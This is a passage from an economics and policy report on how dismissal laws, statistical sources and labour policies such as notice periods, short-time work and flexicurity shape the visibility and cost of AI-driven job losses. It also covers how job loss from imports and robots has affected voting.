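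The fall in adverts was larger in countries with stricter employment protection. Hernæs and Kostøl mention this without qualification, but *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) calls the difference only suggestive and notes that Klein Teeselink and Carey themselves warn of limited statistical power. The dismissal scores vary only between countries, as in Canton's study of AI use, so there are only 39 cases to compare. The fall also seemed smaller in countries that were better prepared for digital technology.

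A larger fall in job adverts also doesn't necessarily mean a larger loss of jobs. Suppose a German and an American firm each have 100 staff and normally advertise ten posts a year to replace people who resign or retire. Both want to shrink to 95. The German firm avoids dismissals and advertises five posts. The American firm dismisses three people whose work AI can do and advertises eight posts, some of them for different skills. Adverts fall by 50% at the German firm and 20% at the American one, though both have cut five jobs. The result from the 39 countries therefore fits the idea that strict rules shift the adjustment from dismissals to hiring, but it can't show whether they change the total number of jobs lost.

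Albanesi et al. (2024) compared European countries in the years before ChatGPT. On average, occupations more exposed to AI increased their share of employment, especially those with many young and skilled workers. The size of the increase varied between countries and seemed to be linked to employment protection laws, as well as education, competition rules and how quickly technology spread. With so many possible explanations and so few countries, the study could not isolate the effect of dismissal law.

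A more convincing test would compare firms under different dismissal rules in the same country, where interest rates and the available AI systems would be the same. The rules become stricter above ten staff in Germany and above 15 in Italy. If dismissal law matters, employment in jobs exposed to AI should have changed differently after 2022 in firms above and below those thresholds.

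## How dismissal rules change what statistics and the public can see

Economists can find missing jobs in payroll records, but most people hear about job losses through layoff announcements and the monthly unemployment rate. Dismissal law affects how many losses appear in either. Strict rules make a large dismissal very public, because the employer has to consult staff, notify officials and often negotiate for months while journalists report on the process. But the same rules give employers a reason to avoid dismissals, for example by leaving posts empty when people retire, and companies rarely announce those cuts.

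Volkswagen's job cuts in Germany were highly public. *The uneven reshaping of Europe's automotive industry* (Litardi, 2026) describes how, after months of negotiations and industrial action, the company announced an agreement in December 2024 to cut more than 35,000 jobs by 2030. The agreement was part of a cost-cutting strategy, but a German insurer that wanted to replace thousands of clerks with AI at once would face much the same public process.

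### One hundred lost posts under two sets of rules

Suppose an insurer has 1,200 employees, 150 of them in one claims office. Over two years, it uses AI to remove 100 of the office's posts. The table shows how it might remove them under loose and strict dismissal rules. All the numbers are invented.

| How the post goes | Loose rules | Strict rules | Where the loss could appear |
|---|---|---|---|
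| Dismissal | 60 | 0 | Official layoff notices, layoff statistics, the press |
| Fixed-term contract expires | 0 | 20 | Surveys that ask people out of work why they left their last job |
| Mutual termination | 5 | 15 | The same surveys, or benefit claims if the worker qualifies |
| Early retirement | 5 | 15 | Pension statistics |
| Post left empty after someone leaves | 30 | 50 | Fewer job adverts and fewer hires |
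| Total | 100 | 100 | Employment totals |

Both offices have shrunk from 150 posts to 50. If the loose-rules office is in the United States and dismisses its 60 people together, it has to file a layoff notice, and a local newspaper can report 60 lost jobs. The strict-rules insurer dismisses nobody, so it has no collective dismissal notice to file and the newspaper has nothing to report.

If the strict-rules insurer dismissed all 100 people at once, the whole cut would become public, compared with only 60 posts in the American case. How much the public sees in a strict country therefore depends heavily on how fast employers want to shrink. While attrition is fast enough for them, AI could remove many jobs with hardly any announcements. If employers then decided attrition was too slow and made a series of large dismissals, the job losses could look sudden, even though the number of posts had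 been falling for years.

### What each source counts

In the United States, the federal WARN Act requires notice only for large layoffs. According to SHRM's *NY Proposes AI Layoff Disclosure Rule Under WARN Act*, it applies when an employer with 100 or more workers lays off at least 50 at a single site. An insurer that dismissed 60 clerks spread evenly across three offices would not have to file. New York's version covers employers with 50 or more full-time staff and applies when they lay off at least 25 people who make up a third of a site's staff, or at least 250 people in total. Neither law requires notice of a hiring freeze.

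Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find jobs, adds up the job cuts that American employers announce. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of the total, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025. AI-related announcements rose again in November after three quiet months, and insurers and makers of consumer products were among the companies citing AI that month.

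These figures imply about 680,000 announced cuts of all kinds in eleven months. American employers usually lay off or discharge well over a million people every month, so announcements cover only a small part of the total. They probably also overrepresent large companies, and employers may carry out the announced cuts later or abandon them.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey covers far more of these movements. It samples employers of all sizes and estimates hires, quits, layoffs, other departures and vacancies. Dismissals too small for a WARN notice count towards its layoff figures, and a hiring freeze lowers its hiring figures. But the bureau publishes the results by industry, not occupation, so a fall in the hiring of claims clerks might not show in the insurance industry's total. The survey also doesn't ask employers whether AI was the reason.

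Eurofound, an EU agency that studies work and living conditions, runs the European Restructuring Monitor. It tracks announcements that affect at least 100 workers, or 10% of the staff at firms with more than 250 employees. The invented insurer, which has 1,200 staff, would qualify if it announced 100 cuts but not if it announced 99, or about 8% of its staff. Litardi warns that the monitor misses many cuts at car-parts suppliers, most of which are small or medium-sized. It would miss cuts at small translation agencies and accountancy firms for the same reason.

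The monitor's timing can also mislead. It records Volkswagen's cuts under 2024, although the company will make them gradually until 2030. The cuts in that one agreement equal about two-thirds of the roughly 53,000 net job losses the monitor recorded for EU carmakers that year.

Vacancy data are the most useful source on posts that employers leave empty. However, statisticians normally count a post as vacant only while the employer is trying to fill it, so an abandoned post drops out of the figures. Employers also advertise less when sales fall or borrowing becomes expensive, so a fall in vacancies is not necessarily due to AI. Vacancy data can also exaggerate job losses where employers rely on attrition, as can the job adverts in the 39-country study.

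The unemployment rate includes only people who have no job and are looking for one. It does not count a clerk who takes early retirement or a graduate who wanted to work in insurance but took a job in a café. If an insurer leaves posts unfilled and the people it would have hired find other work, even at much lower pay, unemployment would not rise.

### The missing American office jobs

Hidden job losses also occur where dismissal is easy. *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, published in November 2026, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected. The report came from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. The researchers said the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place" (quoted in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*).

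To get this figure, the researchers extended the 2005 to 2019 growth path of white-collar employment to the present. There would be about 33.4 million white-collar jobs if that growth had continued, but there are about 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by only about 700,000 since April 2023, so more than half of the missing jobs are ones that employers never created. The rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period, so a general slump is an unlikely explanation.

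The estimate depends on how fast white-collar employment would have grown without AI. If its underlying growth had slowed by 0.2 percentage points a year after 2019, for instance because fewer people were reaching working age, nearly a third of the gap would disappear. The researchers also caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may account for part of the gap.

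Entry-level job postings give some support to an AI explanation. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while the share across the whole economy barely changed. Higher interest rates alone might not explain that difference, although they could if those industries rely more on borrowing.

Even if AI caused only a third of the gap, that would be 500,000 jobs, about two and a half times the number of cuts that employers attributed to AI in 2025 and 2026 in the Challenger figures Giella reports. American employers can dismiss staff cheaply but still seem to have made much of the adjustment by not hiring, so part of it is hidden even without strict dismissal rules. Such rules would hide more by turning some of the remaining layoffs into expired contracts and early retirements.

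### Why employers may overstate or hide AI's part

Even a complete count of lost jobs would not show how many were lost because of AI. Employers know the most about why they cut jobs, but they may prefer not to say. A company with falling sales can make a layoff sound like progress by attributing it to AI. Stan (2026), in *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*, reports that 55% of employers regret cutting jobs for AI, according to the research firm Forrester. Forrester expects half of those layoffs to be quietly reversed, with employers hiring abroad or at lower wages. If Forrester is right, many of the cuts attributed to AI replaced expensive workers with cheaper ones, and the headline figures will not show the reversal.

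Dismissal law changes employers' incentive to cite AI as the reason for dismissals. An American employer needs no reason to dismiss anyone, so it can publicly give whichever reason sounds best to investors. After the Beijing and Hangzhou rulings, a Chinese employer that cites AI for an individual dismissal risks paying double severance, so it may well give a different reason. In France, technological change is a lawful ground for dismissal, but the employer has to be ready to prove it.

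Strict dismissal rules can also expose an employer's false explanation for a dismissal. The Bilbao court learned that a furnace maker had used AI as a pretext only because Spanish law required the company to justify the dismissal and the case brought its internal documents into evidence. In an ordinary at-will dismissal, the worker would have no comparable way to test the employer's explanation.

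#### The Littler survey

The share of European employers that had cut staff because of AI rose from 13% to 28% in a year, according to Littler's *European Employers Face Uncertain Outlook Amid Accelerating AI Adoption* (2026). Littler, a large employment law firm, surveyed nearly 500 executives, in-house lawyers and human-resources managers across Europe in August and September 2026.

The firm's press release attributes the cuts to AI, but the survey result is broader. LawFuel's *AI Is Cutting Jobs And Is Now Helping Employees Sue Their Bosses* (2026), a sponsored article about the survey, describes the cuts as linked to "actual or anticipated AI use". The 28% would therefore include an insurer that dismissed clerks because it expected better software next year. The figure is a share of employers, not jobs, so it would also include a company that cut two posts out of 5,000.

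Survey figures depend heavily on wording. Chambers' *AI and managing political opinions in the workplace cited as challenges* reports that 51% of employers in the 2025 survey had cut staff because of AI, were doing so or were considering it, almost four times the 13% figure for the same year. It also quotes Barry Reynolds, a Littler partner, who said that AI is usually one of many factors in a decision to reduce staff.

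A rise of 15 percentage points is too large to be chance if both samples were random, but surveys of this kind rarely use random samples. The mix of respondents may also have changed. Littler describes 51% of the 2026 group as top executives, and 64% of the 2025 group as top executives or others in leadership positions. Littler also has a commercial interest, since it represents employers in disputes with workers and in October 2026 announced partnerships with two companies to help employers manage workforce changes that involve AI. The rise is still plausible, because S&P Global's *AI impact on employment 2026* (2026) also found a shift towards job losses from AI among large companies over the past year.

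In Littler's American survey, published in April 2026, a lower share of employers, 15%, had cut staff or were doing so because of expected gains from AI. Littler ran the surveys months apart and worded the answers differently, so the gap does not show that European employers dismiss more people for AI. A comparison within the American survey is safer. In that survey, 20% had reduced hiring or were doing so, which means that even employers with cheap dismissals were more likely to reduce hiring than to cut staff.

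The European survey also found that 36% of employers whose measures affected existing staff had faced formal legal challenges. Those challenges leave a record that a hiring freeze does not, because people who were never hired have no dismissal to contest.

### Attempts to collect better data

#### New York and other states

In March 2025 New York became the first state to ask about AI on its layoff notices. Employers tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and name the technology. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) reports that more than 160 companies filed notices in roughly the first year, and none cited AI or automation.

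AI may have played no part in those layoffs, but employers also had good reasons to leave the box empty. New York added the question without amending the underlying law, defining the term or explaining whether a partial cause counts. Gutstein and Uddin (2025), in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*, call the checkbox mandatory, while National Law Review says employers may wonder whether it is optional. Employers across the country were publicly blaming AI for tens of thousands of cuts over the same period, so the lack of checked boxes is weak evidence that AI was not involved.

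New York's legislature has since passed a much broader bill, the AI Labor Information Act. It would require listed companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year how many people AI had displaced, how many hours it had cut and how many jobs it had created. They would also have to report posts they chose not to refill because of AI (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026). In the invented example, this could bring 30 of the American insurer's 100 lost posts into public statistics for the first time. Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed the bill by early September 2026, and its supporters were pressing for a decision (*New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation*, 2026).

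Reporting unfilled posts would still require judgement. If five clerks leave in a year when AI improves and claims fall, even an honest manager may not know which change made it unnecessary to replace them. Employers could also avoid the question by deleting a post from the budget months before they introduce the software.

A California law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 will require employers, from July 2027, to disclose when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff. The state will publish a summary every quarter. The law does not change the size thresholds for layoff notices (Littler, *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, 2026), so it will reveal the cause of layoffs that would have been public anyway, but few additional layoffs. A Connecticut law in force since October 2026 also links layoff notices to AI.

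#### The federal bill

In 2025 Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. Giella reports that the bill would require companies and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor about layoffs linked to AI, and that the results would appear in a public report. Members of both parties introduced a House version in June 2026. Congress had not passed either bill by early December, and both will lapse unless it acts before its term ends in January 2027.

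A national law would at least apply the same definition in every state. It would also help compare countries, but only if other governments collected similar figures.

#### The proposal for EU monitoring

The EU has no dedicated system for tracking AI's effect on jobs. In October 2026 Goodger and Wierzbicka (2026), in *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI’s Impact on Jobs*, proposed one after a workshop of economists, officials and campaigners in Brussels. The participants gave priority to four indicators:

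- vacancies for junior jobs
- AI exposure and adoption in each occupation
- changes in the structure of firms that AI has caused
- the labour share, meaning the part of national income that goes to workers

Data on junior vacancies would help to reveal hiring freezes. The labour share could fall even if unemployment stayed low, for example because people had moved into worse-paid work, but many other things affect that share too.

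Goodger and Wierzbicka also want AI companies to give researchers access to data on how people use their systems. Current adoption figures rely on what workers and firms report about themselves, and AI companies have an interest in making adoption look inevitable. The new unit would belong to the European Commission's employment department and publish live dashboards instead of occasional reports. So far the Commission has committed only to an expert group, which will develop scenarios and suggest better tools for monitoring and early warning.

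The four indicators do not include expired contracts, mutual terminations or early retirements, which account for half of the lost posts in the hypothetical office with strict rules. Governments may already have much of this information. The study of young Spaniards' first jobs, for example, had data that distinguished permanent jobs that ended in dismissal from those that ended in other ways. If national statistics offices published such figures by occupation every quarter, the public could see whether these exits were rising fastest in the work AI does best.

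## What slower displacement gains and costs workers

Better statistics would show how fast people are losing work to AI, but not whether a slower pace would be good for them. A claims clerk who keeps a job for two extra years earns two more years' pay. Beyond that, the value of the delay depends on how easily the clerk can then find other work and on who else has lost out because of it.

### Longer notice in Sweden

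Notice periods delay job loss by a known amount, which makes them easier to study than dismissal rules in general. Many Swedish collective agreements give white-collar workers over 55 with ten years' service an extra six months' notice. *Mandatory notice and layoff, job search, and efficiency* (Cederlöf, Fredriksson and colleagues, 2024) compares people who received notice between 2005 and 2016, either shortly before or shortly after they turned 55. The two groups were otherwise alike, so any later differences between them should come from the rule.

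Workers just under 55 got 6.7 months' notice on average, and those just over got 2.6 months more. The difference is less than six months partly because not everyone qualified for the longer notice and some employers paid severance instead. The older group stayed with their old employer 1.3 months longer and spent about that much less time out of work. They started new jobs no later than the younger group and took a smaller pay cut, 6.1% compared with 9.3%, although this pay advantage disappeared within two years.

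Extra notice helped workers more than extra severance pay. Each additional month of notice cut time out of work by 0.6 months and raised pay in the next job by 1.7%. A month's salary in severance lengthened time out of work by 1.5 months and had no clear effect on pay. Cederlöf and colleagues explain this by showing that people search more effectively while they still have a job. For the same amount of searching, they were 12% to 28% more likely to find a new job than unemployed people were.

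Longer notice brought gains worth 1.16 months' pay per worker, but it also had costs. People who know they are leaving produce about a third less, and this lost output cost 0.49 months' pay. Keeping people in jobs that were no longer productive cost another 0.38. The net gain of 0.29 is too imprecise to rule out a loss, and it excludes any effect on hiring.

The benefits also depend on other employers having vacancies, which will be scarcer if they are all automating the same work.

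### Earnings after job loss in seven countries

In *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries*, Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues (2023) measured what happens to workers who lose their jobs despite employment protection. They studied workers aged 50 or under who had spent at least three years with their employer and lost their jobs in a mass layoff or closure. They matched each one to a similar worker who had not been displaced, and followed both for five years. Earlier national studies had used such different methods that Danes could appear to lose more than Italians.

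| Country | Workers losing a job this way each year | Earnings after 1 year | Earnings after 5 years | Chance of having work after 5 years | Daily pay of those in work after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1.3% | −20% | −11% | −4 points | −8% |
| Denmark | 2.8% | −18% | −12% | −4 points | −4% |
| France | 0.7% | −20% | −12% | −6 points | −7% |
| Austria | 2.6% | −39% | −22% | −9 points | −12% |
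| Portugal | 1.9% | −35% | −24% | −17 points | −5% |
| Italy | 3.4% | −40% | −28% | −18 points | −7% |
| Spain | 1.8% | −46% | −33% | −16 points | −17% |

Displaced workers' earnings fell much further in southern Europe than in Scandinavia, mainly because fewer of them found work again. In Italy, Spain and Portugal, people who left work permanently accounted for 75% to 80% of the fall in employment. Those who left permanently were more often women, especially in the south. Differences in workers' age, pay, industry and other recorded characteristics explain little of the gap between countries.

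Job loss can therefore do the most harm where it is relatively rare. Spanish workers were over a third less likely than Danish workers to lose a job in this way, but the losses of those who did were nearly three times as large. Strict rules could contribute to both results because they discourage hiring as well as dismissals.

Other countries do not fit this pattern. France has strict rules and very few mass layoffs, yet its workers lost about as much as Danes. Italy's rules are among the strictest, but mass layoffs were more common there than in any of the other six countries. The Spanish data also begin only in 2007, so they include few years when jobs were easy to find. Italian losses grew from about 25% in the 1990s to 40% in the 2010s.

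Bertheau and colleagues point out that the countries with the smallest losses, Denmark and Sweden, tend to have the most generous welfare states. *Active labour market policies reduce earnings declines following job loss*, from VATT, the Finnish institute where one of the researchers works, puts more weight on training and help with job search. The study covers only seven countries, too few to separate the effects of these policies from those of other differences between north and south.

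### When retraining places run out

Even good retraining programmes can take only so many people at once. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) examines what happens when AI displaces workers faster than these programmes can take them. Its calibrated model covers the speed of AI adoption but does not include dismissal law or firing costs.

In the model, AI eventually takes over 35% of work, and a tenth of that has already happened at the start. The remaining change displaces 31.5% of the workforce whether it comes quickly or slowly. Displaced workers then need to retrain or otherwise find their way into a different job, and the number who manage this each year is

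Z × (1 − e^(−1.26 × U/Z)),

where U is the number of people waiting and Z is the most the system can handle in a year. In the main scenario, Z is 2.6% of the workforce. If 1% of the workforce is waiting, a displaced clerk can expect to take about a year to move into new work. If 10% is waiting, it takes nearly four years.

While they wait, workers can sometimes leave the labour force, for example by claiming disability benefits or retiring early. Leaving is more attractive when the queue is longer, or when many displaced workers move into the same kinds of jobs at once and push down wages there.

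Levy Yeyati compared two speeds of AI adoption. When AI takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual use, 8% of displaced workers leave the labour force for good, compared with 26% when it takes 4.4 years. As a share of the whole workforce, these permanent exits rise from about 2.5% to 8%. At its peak, the faster transition displaces 8.75% of the workforce a year, more than three times what the system can handle.

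The 8% is an input to the model, taken from a January 2024 survey of displaced American workers. In that survey, the share who had left the labour force ranged from 4% of those under 35 to 18% of those aged 55 to 67. The 26% is the model's result and depends heavily on capacity. With half as many places, the two figures rise to 24% and 45%.

Dismissal rules would shorten the queue only if they spread job losses over more years. Strict rules might delay AI adoption by roughly 19 months, according to the earlier estimate. If all the displacement just started 19 months later, its peak would be as high and the queue as long. The delay could still help if governments used it to expand training, but at 5% growth a year, capacity would rise by only about 8% in that time.

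Employers have little reason to consider the queue for training when they displace workers. At the peak of the slower transition, each additional displaced worker costs the others in the queue a total of 1.29 years' average earnings. Five years after the peak, the cost is 0.46 years' earnings. Doubling training capacity cuts the cost at the peak to 0.31 years' earnings, so a government that can add training places quickly has less need to slow displacement.

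### When gradual change is better

Adoption can also be too fast when displaced workers cannot borrow. Suppose a claims clerk will earn a good salary again in five years but has little to live on until then. A bank is unlikely to lend against that future salary, so the clerk must cut spending sharply now. An insurer deciding when to automate compares this year's profits with later ones at the market interest rate and ignores the clerk's greater need for income in the early years.

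In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2024) showed that this makes automation too fast even for a government that does not care about inequality. They calibrated their model to American data, including changes in wages by occupation since 1980. The best policy in their model was a temporary tax on automation that starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. The tax lengthens the half-life of the transition from 16 years to 22.

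The benefits are small and uneven. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80% of their consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%. Society as a whole gains 0.20%. Paying each automated worker about $20,000 would help them just as much, but Beraja and Zorzi estimate that this would cost far more than the United States spends on its programme for workers displaced by trade.

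Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, reached a similar result for the automation of routine jobs, with a best tax of 7.5% to 10% in the first decade. But they found no overall gain from slower progress in the technology itself. A modest tax mainly stops firms from automating where machines are barely cheaper than people, so little output is lost, and the government can redistribute the revenue. Slower progress makes every use of the technology more expensive and raises no revenue.

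A firing cost partly resembles such a tax because it deters the replacements that would save least, and part of the money goes to the person who loses the job. However, it remains after people have had time to adjust, and it also applies when a firm wants to dismiss people for reasons unrelated to automation. These models support temporary taxes, but they therefore offer only weak support for permanently strict dismissal rules.

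### The case against delay

Slower adoption delays the productivity gains for everyone. Levy Yeyati calculated that for the faster, 4.4-year transition to be worth its extra costs, AI would have to raise labour productivity by 7.2% if time outside work has some value to the people who leave, and by 12% if only market output counts. Two scenarios based on OECD estimates put the gain at 4.1% and 9.4%, so only the optimistic one meets the first threshold and neither meets the second. But if AI eventually takes over 25% of work instead of 35%, the first threshold falls to 3.8%, which both estimates exceed.

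Dismissal rules have drawbacks besides any effect on AI. Georgieff cites studies finding that strict rules slow the movement of workers from less productive to more productive firms and reduce productivity growth within firms.

People already out of work may lose the most, because an employer that shrinks its workforce through attrition stops offering jobs they could have applied for. Strict employment protection rules help them only if the rules also delay the employer's use of AI.

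Postponed job cuts may also come all at once in a recession. Suppose an insurer has 100 permanent clerks, AI lets 70 do all the work, and 10% leave each year. After a year of replacing nobody, the insurer has 90 clerks doing the work of 70. It can afford this while business is good. In a recession, it has less money to pay surplus staff and fewer claims for them to handle, and fewer of them leave because they are afraid to quit. The insurer may then decide to pay for 20 dismissals at once, just as its competitors do the same and hardly anyone is hiring. If an American insurer had dismissed 30 clerks in a good year, they would have looked for work in a better job market. The theory of firing costs predicts this pattern, but AI has not been in wide use long enough to test the prediction in a deep recession.

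### Dismissal rules, short-time work and flexicurity

Governments have other ways to protect people whose work disappears. Short-time work schemes, common in Europe, let a firm cut its employees' hours without dismissing them, and the state replaces part of the lost pay. Flexicurity lets the firm dismiss people easily and supports them afterwards. The table compares what would happen to the insurer's 30 surplus clerks under these two approaches and under strict dismissal rules if demand for clerks never recovered.

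| | Who pays | What happens to the 30 clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Strict dismissal rules | The employer, and indirectly job seekers and new recruits | They stay until they leave or the employer pays to dismiss them |
| Short-time work | Mostly the state, while staff lose some pay | All 100 work fewer hours until the subsidy ends, and then 30 are surplus again |
| Flexicurity | Taxpayers, and dismissed workers whose next job pays less | They lose their jobs soon and get benefits and help to find other work |

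#### Short-time work

Short-time work is designed for temporary trouble. In April 2020, at the start of the pandemic, more than 16% of the working-age population of Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom was on short-time work, according to *Should We Insure Workers or Jobs During Recessions?* (Giupponi, Landais and Lapeyre, 2021). The United States relied on unemployment insurance instead, and the share of people receiving it rose from about 2% to 12%.

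Short-time work schemes can be good value in a short recession. Cahuc, Kramarz and Nevoux found in *The Heterogeneous Impact of Short-Time Work* that the French scheme saved jobs at firms hit hard by the 2008–2009 recession, and that those firms recovered quickly. Other firms also took the money, which raised the cost of each job saved. In Italy, each euro paid to workers under such a scheme cost the state about €1.07 once changes in behaviour are included. The usual estimates for unemployment insurance are €1.50 to €2.50 for each extra euro of benefit, because people stay unemployed longer when benefits are more generous.

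Workers on short-time work fare much worse when demand does not return, because firms that do not recover eventually dismiss them anyway. Giupponi and colleagues compared workers who went onto short-time work in Germany and Italy around the 2008 crisis. Three years later, the German workers' earnings had fully recovered. In Italy, where the recession lasted much longer, workers still earned 30% less than before and were little better off than people who had lost their jobs at the start.

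AI that permanently takes over part of an occupation would be closer to the Italian case. If each of the 100 clerks earns 60,000 euros and works 30% fewer hours, and the state replaces 60% of the lost pay, the subsidy costs 1.08 million euros a year. Paying 30 unemployed clerks 60% of their salary would cost the same. But unemployed clerks stop drawing benefits when they find new jobs, whereas clerks on short hours have little reason to look for new ones.

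In Germany, the federal employment agency's research institute, IAB (2026), opposed a further extension of short-time benefits because it considers the country's current economic weakness structural. It warned that the extension might delay necessary change and reported that an earlier one had no positive effect on employment. In *That's why we need the Transformation Short-Time Work Allowance*, the metalworkers' union IG Metall calls for a separate allowance for firms undergoing structural change, including digitalisation. Such an allowance would suit a permanent fall in demand better if clerks had to spend the free hours training for different work.

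Short-time work also favours people who are already fairly secure. During the pandemic, it mostly protected Germans with higher incomes, while unemployment insurance went more often to young people and those with less education. Short-time work doesn't help graduates who were never hired, because it only covers people who already have jobs.

#### Flexicurity

Danish workers have some of the smallest earnings losses in the seven-country comparison, but they still earn 12% less five years after a layoff. That figure excludes unemployment benefits, so their total income probably falls by less.

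Sweden has stricter dismissal rules than Denmark, and France has much stricter ones, yet displaced workers lose about as much in all three countries. Easy dismissal may therefore not be what makes the Danish system work. The comparison suggests that support after a job loss matters more to workers than how easily employers can dismiss them, although loose rules may still help by making firms more willing to hire. Georgieff describes unemployment benefits and help with finding work as generally preferable to dismissal rules for providing income and easing moves between jobs.

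Generous unemployment benefits can also keep people from giving up on finding work. Levy Yeyati uses American evidence on people who had been unemployed for at least six months. Each month, 9.3% of them left the labour force. Ten extra weeks of benefits reduced that share by about half a percentage point, with little effect on how many found jobs.

Of the three approaches, flexicurity is best suited to a permanent fall in demand for an occupation because it pays people to move to another. But it also lets firms dismiss staff as fast as AI allows, which could create the long queues in Levy Yeyati's model. Denmark would then need to expand training quickly, and the clerks would need jobs to train for. Employers would also have little reason to slow dismissals, since taxpayers would cover most of the cost of supporting dismissed workers.

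Severance paid by the employer would address that last problem, but the Swedish results suggest that longer notice would help the clerk more. Longer notice makes the employer bear some of the cost and gives the employment service several months to find the clerk a training place before the salary stops.

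## How job loss changed votes, and whether protection softened the effect

Job losses can change how people vote, including people who keep their jobs. When an insurer in a small town cuts its claims office from 100 people to 70, a permanent clerk may keep their job but worry about losing it later. A temporary clerk may be out of work because the insurer let their contract expire. A teacher at the local school may have a secure job but see shops close. Any of them might vote differently at the next election, but dismissal law protects the permanent clerk most.

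The best evidence on this comes from Chinese imports and industrial robots, which economists also used to study the job losses themselves.

### Chinese imports and western European elections

Colantone and Stanig (2017), in *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism*, studied 76 national elections in 15 western European countries between 1988 and 2007. As in the employment studies, they estimated each region's exposure to Chinese imports from its mix of industries. They then compared districts within each election.

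An extra 50 euros of Chinese imports per worker over the two years before an election raised the radical right's share of the vote by about 0.7 percentage points. Fifty euros is the difference between a region at the 25th percentile of exposure and one at the 75th. The effect is modest but not trivial, since radical-right parties averaged only 5% of the vote. Exposed districts also moved towards nationalist and right-wing parties in general.

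Colantone and Stanig repeated the analysis with about 60,000 survey responses, which let them compare people with different jobs. The estimated effect on radical-right voting was only a third as large as in the original analysis. It was about the same for service and public-sector workers, whose jobs did not compete with Chinese factories, as for everyone else. Local decline therefore seems to have changed the votes of people such as teachers too.

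Colantone and Stanig argue that governments once won support for free trade by promising to compensate the people it hurt. As companies became freer to move their money to low-tax countries, that promise lost credibility, and voters turned to parties that offered to keep imports out. They conclude that governments need to compensate people better. Their estimates do not test this conclusion, because districts in the same country have the same unemployment benefits and dismissal law. The 0.7-point estimate is an average across countries as different as Britain and Portugal.

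### Chinese imports and American elections

*Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) used a similar design for the United States. The table compares places at the 75th and 25th percentiles of exposure to Chinese imports. Each figure is the change in the more exposed place minus the change in the less exposed place, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Period | Extra change |
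|---|---|---|
| Chance that a Republican wins the seat in the House of Representatives | 2002–2010 | +11.8 |
| Chance that a conservative Republican wins it | 2002–2016 | +13.2 |
| Turnout among registered voters | 2002–2010 | +2.6 |
| Fox News's share of the cable news audience | 2004–2012 | +5.2 |
| Republican share of the presidential vote | 2000–2008 | +0.9 |

The second and last results are only marginally significant. Republicans became much more likely to win seats, although their share of the congressional vote did not rise. They seem to have gained votes in close districts, while Democrats gained them in districts that were already safe for either party. Under proportional representation, which most western European countries use, the same change in votes would have moved far fewer seats. Comparing the American and European results therefore cannot show what labour rules contributed.

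The political effect of exposure to imports also varied within the United States. Conservative Republicans gained in counties where most people of voting age were non-Hispanic white. In the other counties, exposure raised the chance of electing a liberal Democrat by 21.5 percentage points and lowered the chance of electing a moderate Democrat by almost as much. Autor and colleagues call their evidence strong but not definitive, and warn that splitting the data this way increases the risk of chance findings.

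Import competition may have changed votes in two ways. Imports reduced local tax revenue and increased the need for government support, so different groups may have backed politicians who they thought would favour them in the competition for public money. Economic losses may also lead people to identify more with their nation or ethnic group and less with their class. In one model of this shift in identity, people who lose from globalisation want more protection from trade but less redistribution. If that is right, generous benefits might do little to change their votes.

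### Robots and individual voters

Regional averages can hide the fact that robots help some residents and harm others. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) therefore estimates each person's exposure, using data on 13 western European countries from 1999 to 2015.

Anelli and colleagues estimated each person's exposure to robots by predicting which occupations that person would probably have had in the labour market before robots spread. They combined these predictions with how easily machines could do each occupation and how quickly the country was installing robots. A person's current job is a poor guide to exposure, because robots may already have pushed them out of factory work.

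People three-quarters of the way up the exposure ranking were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people a quarter of the way up, according to Bocconi University, where the three researchers worked. Average support was again around 5%. The 3.5-point figure compares individuals, while the 0.7-point figure for imports compares regions, so robots did not necessarily have five times the effect of imports. Dolan (2022) reports in *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds* that exposure also increased support for the radical left, though by less.

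This measure of exposure includes people who never lost a job. Stanig told Dolan that the exposed group includes young people who cannot find the stable factory job that someone like them might have had a generation earlier. More exposed people were also less likely to have a permanent contract. A hiring freeze could therefore have political effects that dismissal rules would not prevent, even if nobody is dismissed.

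Stanig suspects that people hurt by automation and trade turned to the right partly because trade unions had declined. In early 2022 the researchers were still collecting the data to test this.

### Insiders and outsiders

Workers may disagree about labour policy because they face different risks. This is the central idea of the theory of insiders and outsiders, which the political scientist David Rueda developed in the 2000s. Insiders have permanent jobs and want to keep the rules that make them expensive to dismiss. Outsiders, who are unemployed or have temporary contracts, gain little from these rules, which may also make permanent jobs harder to get. They therefore have more reason to want generous benefits, training or policies that create jobs.

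In the town with the shrinking claims office, the permanent clerk might support a party that promises to make redundancies harder. The temporary clerk might prefer one that promises higher unemployment benefits, and might welcome looser dismissal rules if they led insurers to hire more people. A left-wing party that wants both votes has to decide which promise to prioritize.

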